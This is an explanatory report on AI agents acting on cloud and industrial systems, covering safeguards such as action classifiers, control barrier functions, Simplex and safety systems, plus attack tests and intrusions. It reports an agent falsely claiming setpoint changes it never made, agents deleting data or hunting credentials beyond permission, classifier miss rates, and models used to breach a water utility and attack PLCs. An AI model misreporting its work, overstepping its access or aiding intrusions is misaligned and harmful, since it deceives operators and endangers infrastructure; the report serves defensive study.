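Written instructions can make an agent less likely to delete something but can't prevent it, because other text the model reads can outweigh them and the cloud provider never receives them. They are still worth writing because they take minutes and often work, as they did for seven of the eight models in Shah's log tests.

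Training can make a model follow such rules more reliably. NIST's request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions one approach, instruction hierarchy, in which the model prioritizes its operator's instructions over text from other sources. Like written rules, such training changes how often a model attempts something harmful but doesn't change its permissions.

A classifier adds a separate check on each proposed action. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. The agent's arguments therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them.

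In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, this system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to.

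PocketOS was using Cursor, so this classifier wasn't running. The classifier might well have stopped the deletion, since its rules cover both searching for other credentials and destroying data without clear consent. But it doesn't check Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and searching files, so an agent could use those tools to find a token, and the classifier could not block the agent until it tried to use that token.

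In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs measured how much a second model's check helps against prompt injection. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models with Anthropic's classifier on, but those models resisted almost every attack without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier helps.

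Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, although its own experiment suggests that a routine permission prompt is a poor way to do it. Limits on credentials work even when nobody is paying attention. If a company's agents attempted ten unauthorised deletions a year, the classifier, with its 17% miss rate, would let one or two through on average, whereas all ten would fail if no credential within the agents' reach permitted deletion.

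## How an agent's command reaches a physical process, and what can stop it

A cloud provider refuses a request if its credential lacks the right permission. But many industrial controllers require no credential and carry out any correctly formatted command they receive. A plant therefore depends more on checking what a command would physically do, and on safety equipment that no agent can reach.

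### From the agent to the water

Suppose a water utility lets an agent decide how fast a storage tank fills. The agent sends a new inflow setpoint to the SCADA system, which writes the value into the memory of the tank's PLC. *PLCBench* (2026), a study of agents with access to PLCs, explains that a PLC runs its control loop in repeated cycles called scans. On the next scan, the measured inflow is below the setpoint, so the PLC starts to open the inlet valve. The water level rises, and later scans record it.

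| Step | What happens | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to SCADA | The agent requests an inflow | A gateway that offers only approved setpoints; a person's approval |
| SCADA to PLC | SCADA writes the value into the PLC's memory | SCADA's limits on what anyone may enter; network rules on which machines may contact the PLC |
| PLC to valve | The PLC's program opens the valve | Limits and interlocks in the program |
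| Valve to tank | Water flows in | The size of the pipe and the valve's widest opening |
| Tank | The level rises | A separate level switch that closes a second valve; an overflow pipe |

An interlock is a rule in the PLC's program that blocks an action under certain conditions. For example, it can stop the inlet from opening when the tank is nearly full.

An agent that can contact the PLC directly bypasses the gateway, the approval and SCADA's limits. If it can also rewrite the PLC's program, it can remove the interlocks. It still can't widen the pipe or disable a level switch that has no network connection.

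Direct access also makes it easier to act on the wrong target. According to PLCBench, one PLC can identify a pump command by a readable name, while another identifies the same command only by a register number. An agent that confuses two register numbers could change a pump's speed when it meant to change the inflow, and the PLC might accept the value.

### Four degrees of involvement

| Degree | What the agent does at the tank | What can still stop a mistake |
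|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a higher inflow | The operator and every barrier after that |
| Writing controller code | Drafts the program that the PLC runs | The engineer who reviews and tests it; equipment outside the PLC |
| Changing setpoints | Sets the inflow, while the PLC moves the valve | Checks between the agent and the PLC; interlocks; equipment outside the PLC |
| Direct control | Repeatedly decides the valve's position itself | Any filter on its commands; equipment outside the PLC |

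The danger doesn't rise steadily from the first row to the last. A bad setpoint usually shows its effect within minutes, and an operator can correct it, but a faulty line of controller code might cause no trouble for a year, until a storm fills the tank faster than in any test.

Manufacturers most readily describe using AI to give advice and write code. According to Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Mitsubishi Electric Iconics is adding an assistant to its GENESIS SCADA software to draw symbols for operators' screens. The company's Roy Kok expects the first benefits in configuration work, because its customers' systems are largely disconnected from the internet. He says an assistant could also build whole applications from prompts. The symbols matter for safety because they include alarm levels and actions, and a wrong alarm level can mislead an operator. Siemens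 sells a similar assistant that drafts PLC code for engineers.

Some facilities have gone further and let AI systems other than language-model agents control equipment. DeepMind wrote in 2018 that its system was choosing cooling settings for Google data centres every five minutes, and that local controls checked each choice before applying it. In 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that a learned controller had operated valves at a chemical plant for 35 days.

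Most published cases of language models changing setpoints or controlling equipment are experiments. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4, given a few examples, controlled a building's temperature about as well as controllers trained by trial and error. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that send commands to automation equipment through a digital twin, a software model that follows the state of the real equipment.

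Survey results suggest that many owners don't know which degree they have. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37% of industrial organisations in a 2026 SANS Institute survey had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure whether another 26% could. The survey covers all AI, so these percentages don't measure the use of language-model agents.

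The uncertainty is a governance failure, because nobody is responsible for resolving it. One company may supply the AI platform, another the cloud service and a third the industrial equipment, and SANS found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. In a separate survey sponsored by two security vendors, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation, according to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). An owner could settle much of the uncertainty about commands by connecting a spare PLC and trying to change a value on it from the AI platform.

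### Why cloud habits fail in a plant

An operations agent in the cloud can try a repair, check the result and undo it. In a plant, trying a repair may itself cause damage. If an agent sets the level of an acid tank too high and the tank overflows, restoring the old setpoint stops the inflow but doesn't reverse the spill.

Timing is also stricter. A PLC may finish a scan in a few hundredths of a second, while a language model often takes several seconds to reply. In a tank whose level rises 8 mm a second, a five-second delay adds 4 cm, which may be acceptable, but the pressure in a gas line can pass its limit much sooner. CISA warns that AI may not meet a plant's timing requirements and that a cloud connection can add delay. It is safer for the PLC to run the fast loop and for the agent to change only the target.

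Even then, a lost connection can be dangerous. Suppose an agent raises the inflow and plans to lower it a minute later. If the connection fails in between, the PLC keeps filling the tank at the higher rate. The agent should send the flow rate and its duration in one command, so the PLC can stop filling on its own.

Engineers often can't add such features to old equipment. In a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 42% named legacy equipment they can't patch as their biggest cybersecurity risk (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026). Owners can put a separate checking device in front of an old controller, but this isn't always easy either. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said some systems can't even be isolated from the rest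 of the network without serious operational problems (The IT Nerd, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, 2026).

Many industrial protocols also have no way to verify the sender. One is Modbus, which dates from 1979 and remains common. A basic Modbus request to change a value contains the device's address, an operation code, a register number and the new value. It has no field for a password or signature, so the PLC can't distinguish the SCADA server from an agent on an engineer's laptop. A newer version adds encryption and checks identities, but many old controllers don't support it.

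This changes the calculation of what an agent can reach. In the cloud, its reachable actions are those that its credentials permit. In a plant they are

R = N ∪ P(c1) ∪ P(c2) ∪ ...

where N is the set of actions that devices on the same network will carry out without any credential. Removing stray passwords from the agent's machine leaves N unchanged. Only separating the networks, or replacing the devices, makes it smaller.

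Under the ISA/IEC 62443 standards for industrial security, owners divide the plant into zones and allow only listed connections between them. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that a plant following these standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". That is true of the risk from unintended connections, but if the owner has allowed the agent to write setpoints, the same rules will let a harmful setpoint through.

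### A tank that overflows

The water utility's tank has a floor area of 10 m² and overflows at 4.0 m. The water stands at 3.6 m. Customers draw 0.02 m³ a second, and the inflow currently matches this. The agent expects high demand and requests an inflow of 0.10 m³ a second for 60 seconds. The level would reach

3.6 + (0.10 − 0.02) × 60 / 10 = 4.08 m.

The tank would begin to overflow after 50 seconds and spill 0.8 m³, or 800 litres, by the end of the minute.

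Michael Hoffman's SANS report on AI recommends several checks between an AI system and a controller. The checks should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag anything outside the normal range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes. These rules are sensible and inexpensive, but some would miss this request.

A request for 0.10 m³ a second is within the equipment's limits if the inlet can safely carry 0.12. A cap on how fast the inflow may change helps, but whether it prevents an overflow depends partly on the starting level. With a cap of 0.001 m³ a second each second, the inflow reaches only 0.08 after 60 seconds, then takes another 60 seconds to return to 0.02. The level ends at 3.96 m, just below the rim. If the tank had started at 3.7 m, the same inflow would have required a height of 4.06 m, and the tank would have overflowed.

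A person might catch the problem, but only if the approval screen shows the predicted level. "Inflow 0.10 for 60 seconds" looks like an ordinary request, and it would be safe at a starting level of 1 m. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) treats this as a problem of state-dependent safety in natural-language interfaces to industrial controllers, where the same words can be safe or dangerous depending on the state of the plant.

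A filter can take the level into account. Suppose it requires each minute of filling to leave at least half of the remaining margin. The margin is 0.4 m, so the water may rise by up to 0.2 m. That takes 2 m³ of extra water, or 0.033 m³ a second over the minute. Adding the outflow gives a maximum inflow of about 0.053 m³ a second. The filter would reduce the agent's request to that figure, and the level would reach 3.8 m.

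| Minute | Level at start | Highest inflow allowed (m³/s) | Level at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 m | 0.053 | 3.80 m |
| 2 | 3.80 m | 0.037 | 3.90 m |
| 3 | 3.90 m | 0.028 | 3.95 m |
| 4 | 3.95 m | 0.024 | 3.975 m |

However often the agent repeats its request, the calculated level approaches 4.0 m without reaching it.

### Control barrier functions

The filter is a small example of a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues set out a widely used form of the method in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2017). One of their examples was cruise control that keeps the driver's chosen speed unless that would bring the car too close to the one ahead.

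An engineer first chooses a function h that measures the safety margin. It is positive when the process is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the tank, h is 4.0 minus the level. When a controller acts in steps, every command must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now), where 0 < γ ≤ 1.

If h starts at zero or above and every step satisfies this rule, h never becomes negative. The filter chooses the allowed command closest to the one requested, so it leaves a safe request unchanged.

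For the tank, the rule gives

highest inflow = outflow + γ × h × area / time step.

The half-margin rule sets γ to 0.5. Setting it to 1 would allow 0.087 m³ a second and fill the tank to the rim in one minute. A smaller γ leaves more room for error but slows filling, which could matter if a fire brigade needs the water.

The guarantee depends on a correct model of the process. Suppose the filter recalculates once a minute, and a downstream valve closes just after a calculation, stopping the outflow. If this happened in the first minute, the level would reach 3.92 m, which is within the remaining margin. If it happened in the second minute, the tank would have to hold 4.02 m and would overflow. A filter that recalculated every second would detect the faster rise and reduce the inflow in time.

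Engineers can model a water tank with one line of arithmetic, but a chemical reactor is much harder to model. A filter also needs enough control over the process to keep it safe. If rain enters the tank through an opening that nobody can close, eventually there may be no command that satisfies the rule.

### Switching to a simple controller

Another method lets the agent work without adjustment until the process nears a danger point, then takes control away from it. Lui Sha described this method, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the normal work because it performs better. A simple controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, serves as the backup. A third program monitors the process and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose flight computers combine advanced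 control laws with simpler ones based on those of the older 747.

For the tank, the simple controller only has to close the inlet. Suppose the valve takes 20 seconds to close and, to be cautious, that the full 0.10 m³ a second flows until it has closed. The level rises another 0.16 m in that time, so the system must switch controllers before the level passes 3.84 m. If the monitoring program checks the level only every five seconds, the water could rise 0.04 m between checks, so the switching point must be 3.80 m.

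The agent could therefore fill the tank at full speed for 25 seconds before Simplex took over. The barrier filter would have slowed it from the start. Simplex interferes less often, but when it does, it stops the task, and someone must decide when the agent may resume. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan et al., 2020), which applies the method to neural-network controllers, proposes an automatic rule for handing control back.

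Both methods suit language models because neither requires anyone to understand why the agent chose a command. Engineers need to verify only the filter, or the simple controller and the switching rule.

### A language model behind a safety layer

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) tested a related arrangement on real equipment, with a language-model agent adjusting a plant that controls the temperature and humidity of a chamber. Every setpoint change had to pass through a safety layer, whose rules included a list of permitted setpoints for each run and a limit on the total change. In one run, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the dew point approached the upper part of its target range.

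Across 14 runs, the agent sent 61 commands and the layer refused 25 of them, or 41%. The refused commands were not necessarily dangerous. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run's rules did not permit. Eleven of those concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's knowledge base, should be changed together with the supply-air setpoint. The agent was apparently following good advice that conflicted with the rules of the test. In another run, the agent reached the limit on total change and kept requesting more until five consecutive refusals ended the run.

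Every setpoint change during the runs went through the layer, as intended. But the layer could not prevent the agent from reporting changes it had not made. In one run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes. Four of these reports included values it claimed to have read back from the plant. The agent noticed twice that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant.

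An operator who relied on those responses would have believed someone was correcting the temperature when nobody was. In a hotter process, that mistake could be as harmful as a wrong command. Operators should see the plant's own record of commands and readings next to the agent's reports.

### When the sensor is wrong

The tank's filter relies on its level sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 0.3 m too low, so the true level is 3.9 m when the display shows 3.6 m. The filter calculates a margin of 0.4 m and allows a rise of 0.2 m. That would bring the true level to 4.1 m, above the rim. The tank starts to overflow after 30 seconds and spills 1 m³ in the first minute.

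The water can't rise above the rim, so during the spill the sensor reading stays at 3.7 m and the filter calculates that 0.3 m of margin remains. If the agent keeps asking for more water, the filter will allow another 1.5 m³ to overflow every minute. A Simplex switch set at 3.80 m would never act, because the reading never gets that high.

Ordinary wear or an attacker can cause such an error. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, replayed recordings of normal readings while it sabotaged the machines. An agent is no better protected against false readings than a simple program is, and it may explain away a discrepancy that would worry an operator.

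Software can catch some false readings by comparing instruments. A program can use the inflow and outflow to calculate how fast the level should rise. If an attacker replays an old, steady reading while the tank fills, the level will appear constant, and the program can raise an alarm. But the sensor that reads 0.3 m low still shows the correct rise of 0.2 m a minute, so the program can't detect the error this way until the tank is overflowing.

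Three independent level sensors would help. If one shows 3.6 m and the other two show 3.9 m, a filter that uses the middle value will allow a rise of only 0.05 m. The utility must pay for and maintain the extra sensors. Having three sensors does not guarantee independence, because dirt can affect identical sensors in the same way, and an intruder who controls the network may be able to falsify all three readings.

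### Safety instrumented systems

The remedy for the tank is a very small safety instrumented system in which a separate level switch, such as a float, is wired directly to a second inlet valve. If the float rises to 3.95 m, the valve closes, regardless of what the agent, SCADA or the PLC commands or what the main sensor reads.

If the sensor is faulty but the filter works, the water reaches the switch after 15 seconds, and the second valve has another 15 seconds to close before the tank overflows. If the filter also failed and the agent's full request went through, the valve would have only about 6 seconds. The filter is still useful because it gives the switch more time to work.

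Engineers rate such systems by how often they fail when the process needs them. Suppose the switch fails once in every 100 times the water reaches it. If the water reaches it once every two years, the utility can expect one overflow in about 200 years. If a careless agent pushes the water up to the switch every month, the utility can expect one about every eight years, even though nobody has changed the safety system. Utilities should therefore count how often a safety system acts once an agent is in use, and investigate each extra activation as a fault.

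Safety systems respond only to hazards that their designers anticipated. A float switch will not stop an agent from choosing a poor dose of chlorine or wearing out a pump by starting it every few minutes. It can also be expensive for a safety system to shut down a large plant, because restarting it may take days.

The safety system must stay out of the agent's reach. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to tamper with the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. If safety controllers share a network with the ordinary controls, which may be convenient for engineers, an agent with access to both could cause a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it.

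### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and partner agencies concluded that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They reasoned that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that it can mislead human decision-makers by generating plausible but false information.

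The passage is strong but narrower than a ban on AI in control rooms. At the tank, safety decisions would include whether to close the second valve and whether the level switch may be out of service for a day. An agent would also be making a safety decision if it set the limits on inflow, but not if it only chose an inflow within limits that other equipment enforces.

The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no lasting access to the plant. They recommend one-way transfers when data must reach business networks, where they expect most language models to run. An agent there can study the tank's history and advise the operator, but it cannot send commands to the valve. The plant therefore gives up automatic adjustments by the agent, and advice may arrive too late to help when a process changes quickly.

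The agencies do not rule out a route for commands from the AI back to the control system. They ask owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The tank overflows only 50 seconds after the agent's command, so a person who merely watches the screens might react too late. It is more useful here to have a person approve the command before it is sent than to supervise afterward. If an AI system changes the controller's program, the agencies suggest adding points at which a person must intervene, based on safety thresholds or readings from other sensors.

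The agencies also want owners to log the AI under its own identity, control whether a vendor's AI features are on, and test systems outside production first. Owners should set performance and safety thresholds at which a process returns to ordinary automation or manual operation. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mainly address IT, so owners who want precise thresholds have to work them out themselves.

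### Returning to manual operation

Falling back to ordinary automation is fairly simple if the owner planned for it. The tank's PLC stops accepting the agent's commands and runs on a fixed inflow schedule again. Switching to manual operation is much harder, and only 15% of respondents to another 2026 SANS survey said they could fully sustain it for more than 48 hours.

That figure comes from SANS's annual survey of industrial security, which had 696 respondents and is separate from the survey on AI. It circulated widely in November 2026, and according to The IT Nerd, the OT Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, used it in a report calling for stronger protection of industrial systems. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure* (2026) gives a fuller version of the question. It was about safely running critical processes in manual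 mode, without central control from SCADA or a distributed control system, which is SCADA's equivalent in many refineries and chemical plants.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fully capable for more than 48 hours | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |
| Remainder | 11% |

Most of the other 85% were either partially capable or unsure, so the result doesn't mean that 85% of plants would have to stop. Some of the uncertainty may reflect who answered. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* describes them as IT and security professionals, who may not know what operators can do by hand.

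The question also describes a worse situation than losing an agent. If an agent fails and SCADA still works, operators can keep using their screens. They have to operate manually if they can no longer trust SCADA or the PLCs, for instance because an agent has changed controller programs and nobody knows which ones. The 15% is therefore much more relevant to how a serious agent failure might end than to everyday failures.

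Manual work requires many people. Suppose the utility has 40 tanks and one person can cover five, driving between them to read gauges and turn valves. The utility would need eight people on each of three shifts, or 24 a day, while two operators might normally run the same network from a control room. Experience is scarce too, since 68% of the SANS respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

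Security chiefs were far more confident than the main group. All who answered expected their plants to survive a complete compromise of office IT, with 62% counting on temporary manual control. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the security chiefs were a smaller sample and answered a different question. But only 14% of them reported routine technical tests, and they said only 58% of their planning exercises required plant managers, and the engineers and operators who would do the work, to attend.

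Agents could make the shortage of skills worse. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An operator who has not filled a tank by hand for three years is poorly prepared to take over from a failed agent. A utility can preserve those skills by switching the agent off for one shift a month and having operators do its work, though pumping will be somewhat less efficient on those days.

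## AI agents inside industrial networks in tests and intrusions

Much of the public evidence on agents inside industrial networks comes from simulated or real attacks. Researchers have had agents attack laboratory and simulated plants, and a real intruder has used language models to look for a way into a water utility's control systems. Unlike a plant owner's agent, an attacker's agent has to break in first, but it then deals with the same controllers.

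### Booz Allen's laboratory plant

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting company, published one of these tests on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a manufacturing plant. Its network zones contained hundreds of IT and industrial devices, including real PLCs, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight attack objectives that Booz Allen set.

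The staff told the models which network addresses were in scope but gave them no source code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment. They used two advanced models from leading providers and didn't name them, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek press report. The models needed a person's approval before exploiting any flaw or causing any physical effect.

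| Part of the plant | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Network perimeter | One run took just over 16 minutes from the first breach of the perimeter to actions in the control zone |
| SCADA platform | A model took over the control room's display and found a gateway that was already logged in to 14 industrial devices |
| Protective relay, which trips a breaker when it senses an electrical fault | A model recognised it as critical to safety and worked out a possible way to take control of it |
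| PLC | The controller at first refused a command to stop |
| Motor | A local setting blocked a remote start in one run |
| Robotic arm | An agent gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protective zones and movement limits, and moved it |

The model moved the arm, but it only described a path to controlling the relay, which would have worked under the right conditions. On the SCADA platform, the model wrote that it could "make the operator screens lie". *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, points out that the model inferred this capability. The model did replace the display, but nobody tested whether false readings would have fooled a working operator.

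The most useful finding for plant owners is that the gateway had 14 open connections, including connections to every PLC the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could therefore send commands to all of those PLCs without breaking into each one.

Firewalls, network separation and security software on the computers slowed the models, blocked some actions and flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another method or route. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Most of the agents used the devices' own protocols, which often don't check the sender, and some relied on default passwords. Help Net Security doesn't mention a security team trying to stop the models while they worked.

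The 16-minute figure comes from a single run, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how long an attack on a real factory would take. A real attacker wouldn't have to wait for a person's approval, so might be faster. A factory that had changed its default passwords would presumably take longer to compromise, and its staff might respond to the alerts. Still, few plants could count on someone noticing an alert, understanding it and cutting a connection within 15 minutes.

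Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems. A month before the test appeared, Booz Allen (2026) released a report on AI attackers together with a product for defending against them. The company also chose the eight objectives, which makes the perfect score less meaningful. Another laboratory would need to repeat the test to establish how widely the results apply. But the arm was real, so the test is good evidence that a current model can start from a network address and make a physical machine move when the defences are weak.

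### The UK's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models and has no product to sell, runs practice networks for attacks, called cyber ranges. One of them, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial site.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure is little evidence of how it would have handled the industrial equipment. In a separate simulated attack on an office network, it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

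A month later the result had reportedly changed. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives provisional figures showing that Mythos completed Cooling Tower in about three of ten attempts. Even if these are right, ten attempts allow only a rough estimate of the success rate, since the 95% confidence interval for three successes runs from about 11% to 60%.

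AISI cautions that the ranges it used in April lacked active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alerts. It has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office and research network of a fictional company, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its computers. Unlike in AISI's earlier ranges, the designers did not plant an attack path. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in December.

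| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The report describes no industrial equipment in Zero Energy, but Zero Energy is relevant here because an intruder often has to cross an office network to reach a plant. Mythos got stuck in that kind of network in April, and such networks may be a much smaller obstacle for the newer models.

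AISI also cautions that it had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords, and that no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre added that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

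The run from the perimeter to the control zone at Booz Allen took 16 minutes, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took almost 60 times as long. The two tests had different goals and models, so the ratio doesn't measure how well any particular defence works. It does show that an owner whose network is arranged differently can infer little from the 16-minute result.

### Plans without equipment

Frenos, another security company, tested only the planning of attacks. It gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems and asked them to find weaknesses and devise attacks. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Three leading commercial models produced a workable plan in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best non-American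 one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

A workable plan falls well short of a successful attack. Frenos says the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and that its study doesn't show they could choose targets or carry out attacks without a person. The gap between commercial and open-weight models may be more informative than the headline figure because, if it persists, many capable attackers will depend on companies that can monitor and close their accounts. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, similarly reports that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against PLCs used by water utilities.

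Defenders can use this speed too. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) used an AI system called ALOHA to strengthen a water treatment plant's defences in a simulated test. ALOHA adapts an attack to particular equipment and repeats it to find gaps. It worked through an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours, while reconstructing one would normally take weeks. Anthropic has published its own account of the project, presenting it as an example of AI protecting critical infrastructure.

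### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine those from the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

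The attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and organise it into reports in Spanish. Claude planned the intrusion and did most of the technical work, writing tools, testing them and revising them when they failed. One of its scripts had 17,000 lines and 49 modules for tasks such as exploring networks and collecting passwords. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a fully usable one in two days.

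In January, the attacker, already inside the utility's office network, told Claude to gather information there. Claude found a server that connected the office systems to the industrial ones. The attacker had not asked it to look for industrial equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of such systems, but Claude recognised the server as a possible route to the plant and rated it a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, prepared lists of likely passwords and ran an automated attempt to log in.

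None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. So Claude did not command a pump or a valve, and it is unknown what it would have done after a successful login.

Dragos also found no new industrial technique. The tools used publicly available methods, which Claude applied quickly. Claude also explained what the server was for, which may have mattered more, because an intruder who finds an industrial gateway without knowing what it does may ignore it and look for other data, such as payroll records.

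Dragos concludes that firewalls and passwords remain necessary but that owners increasingly need to monitor their industrial networks as well. It sells such monitoring, which is a reason to discount the recommendation somewhat. It also says that public discussion has exaggerated the danger and that it had not observed real attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. These findings are easier to trust because they don't help its sales.

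### The warning about Siemens controllers

The Monterrey attacker never reached a controller, but in August 2026 five US agencies warned that other attackers were using AI-written scripts directly against programmable logic controllers (PLCs). *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) covers a widely used family of these controllers. The advisory describes both the activity the agencies say they observed and what they believe its purpose is, and these deserve different degrees of confidence.

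| Kind of statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Reported activity | Attackers search for S7 controllers exposed to the internet, use AI to write and quickly revise scripts, and disguise them as monitoring tools. They get into devices with default or minimal password protection, and read and write data in controllers' memory |
| Assessment of purpose | The attackers are probably studying their targets, refining their methods on particular models and preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure later |
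| Possible consequences | Interrupted production or public services, injuries, damaged equipment and stolen process data |

The activity in the first row is serious even without the assessment. Writing to a controller's memory may change a setpoint, though it may be harmless if the value is unused. The agencies don't specify which values the attackers changed, and say the writes may have been reconnaissance, testing or preparation. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, summarises the activity as primarily reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

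The advisory doesn't explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have evidence they can't publish, but readers have to take the claim on trust. A finished script can run without a language model, so the advisory describes attackers who program with AI's help, not an agent choosing commands inside a plant.

The agencies' main advice is to find every S7 controller, take it off the internet, install updates, turn on its password protection and watch for unexpected commands. These steps work regardless of who or what wrote the script. The targeted models include a line of safety controllers, which makes it more important to keep safety equipment on its own network.

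The agencies add that owners may not realise their controllers are exposed, especially when an outside contractor maintains them over a remote connection. An owner who doesn't know about that connection can't decide whether to let an agent use it.

### Physical damage and the owner's own agent

Attackers have recently caused physical damage, but the known cases don't show that AI helped them. Help Net Security reports that in the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure. A gas-turbine plant in the UK was also stopped for four days by an attack. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. Yeni Şafak reports that hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems in France to spoil food and start fires.

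These cases all began with outsiders, so they don't show how often an owner's own agent has injured someone or shut down a plant by mistake. Cyera's count of 30 disruptive AI incidents doesn't show this either, because it isn't limited to industrial plants.

Even a complete absence of public cases would be weak evidence that such agents are safe, partly because language models typically work in the office, as CISA notes, and have had little chance to do harm. Suppose agents with write access have run for a total of n plant-years and caused no serious accident. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate, the highest yearly rate that still has a 5% chance of producing none is about

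3 / n.

For 200 plants over one year, that is 3 / 200, or 1.5% per plant per year. Now suppose that only a share s of accidents becomes public. The limit rises to

3 / (s × n).

If one accident in ten becomes public, a lack of reported accidents at those 200 plants is compatible with an annual rate of 15%, or about one accident for every seven plants. The figures are invented, but they show how under-reporting can make a lack of reported accidents weak evidence of safety.

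Such incidents are likely to be under-reported. A company has little incentive to announce that its own software flooded a pumping station. Investigators may also miss the agent's role. If an agent sends a bad setpoint through the SCADA server, the PLC's record may show only that the server changed the setpoint, so investigators may blame an operator or a faulty sensor. When a safety system stops the process in time, staff may record a routine shutdown and never ask why the process came so close to its limit.

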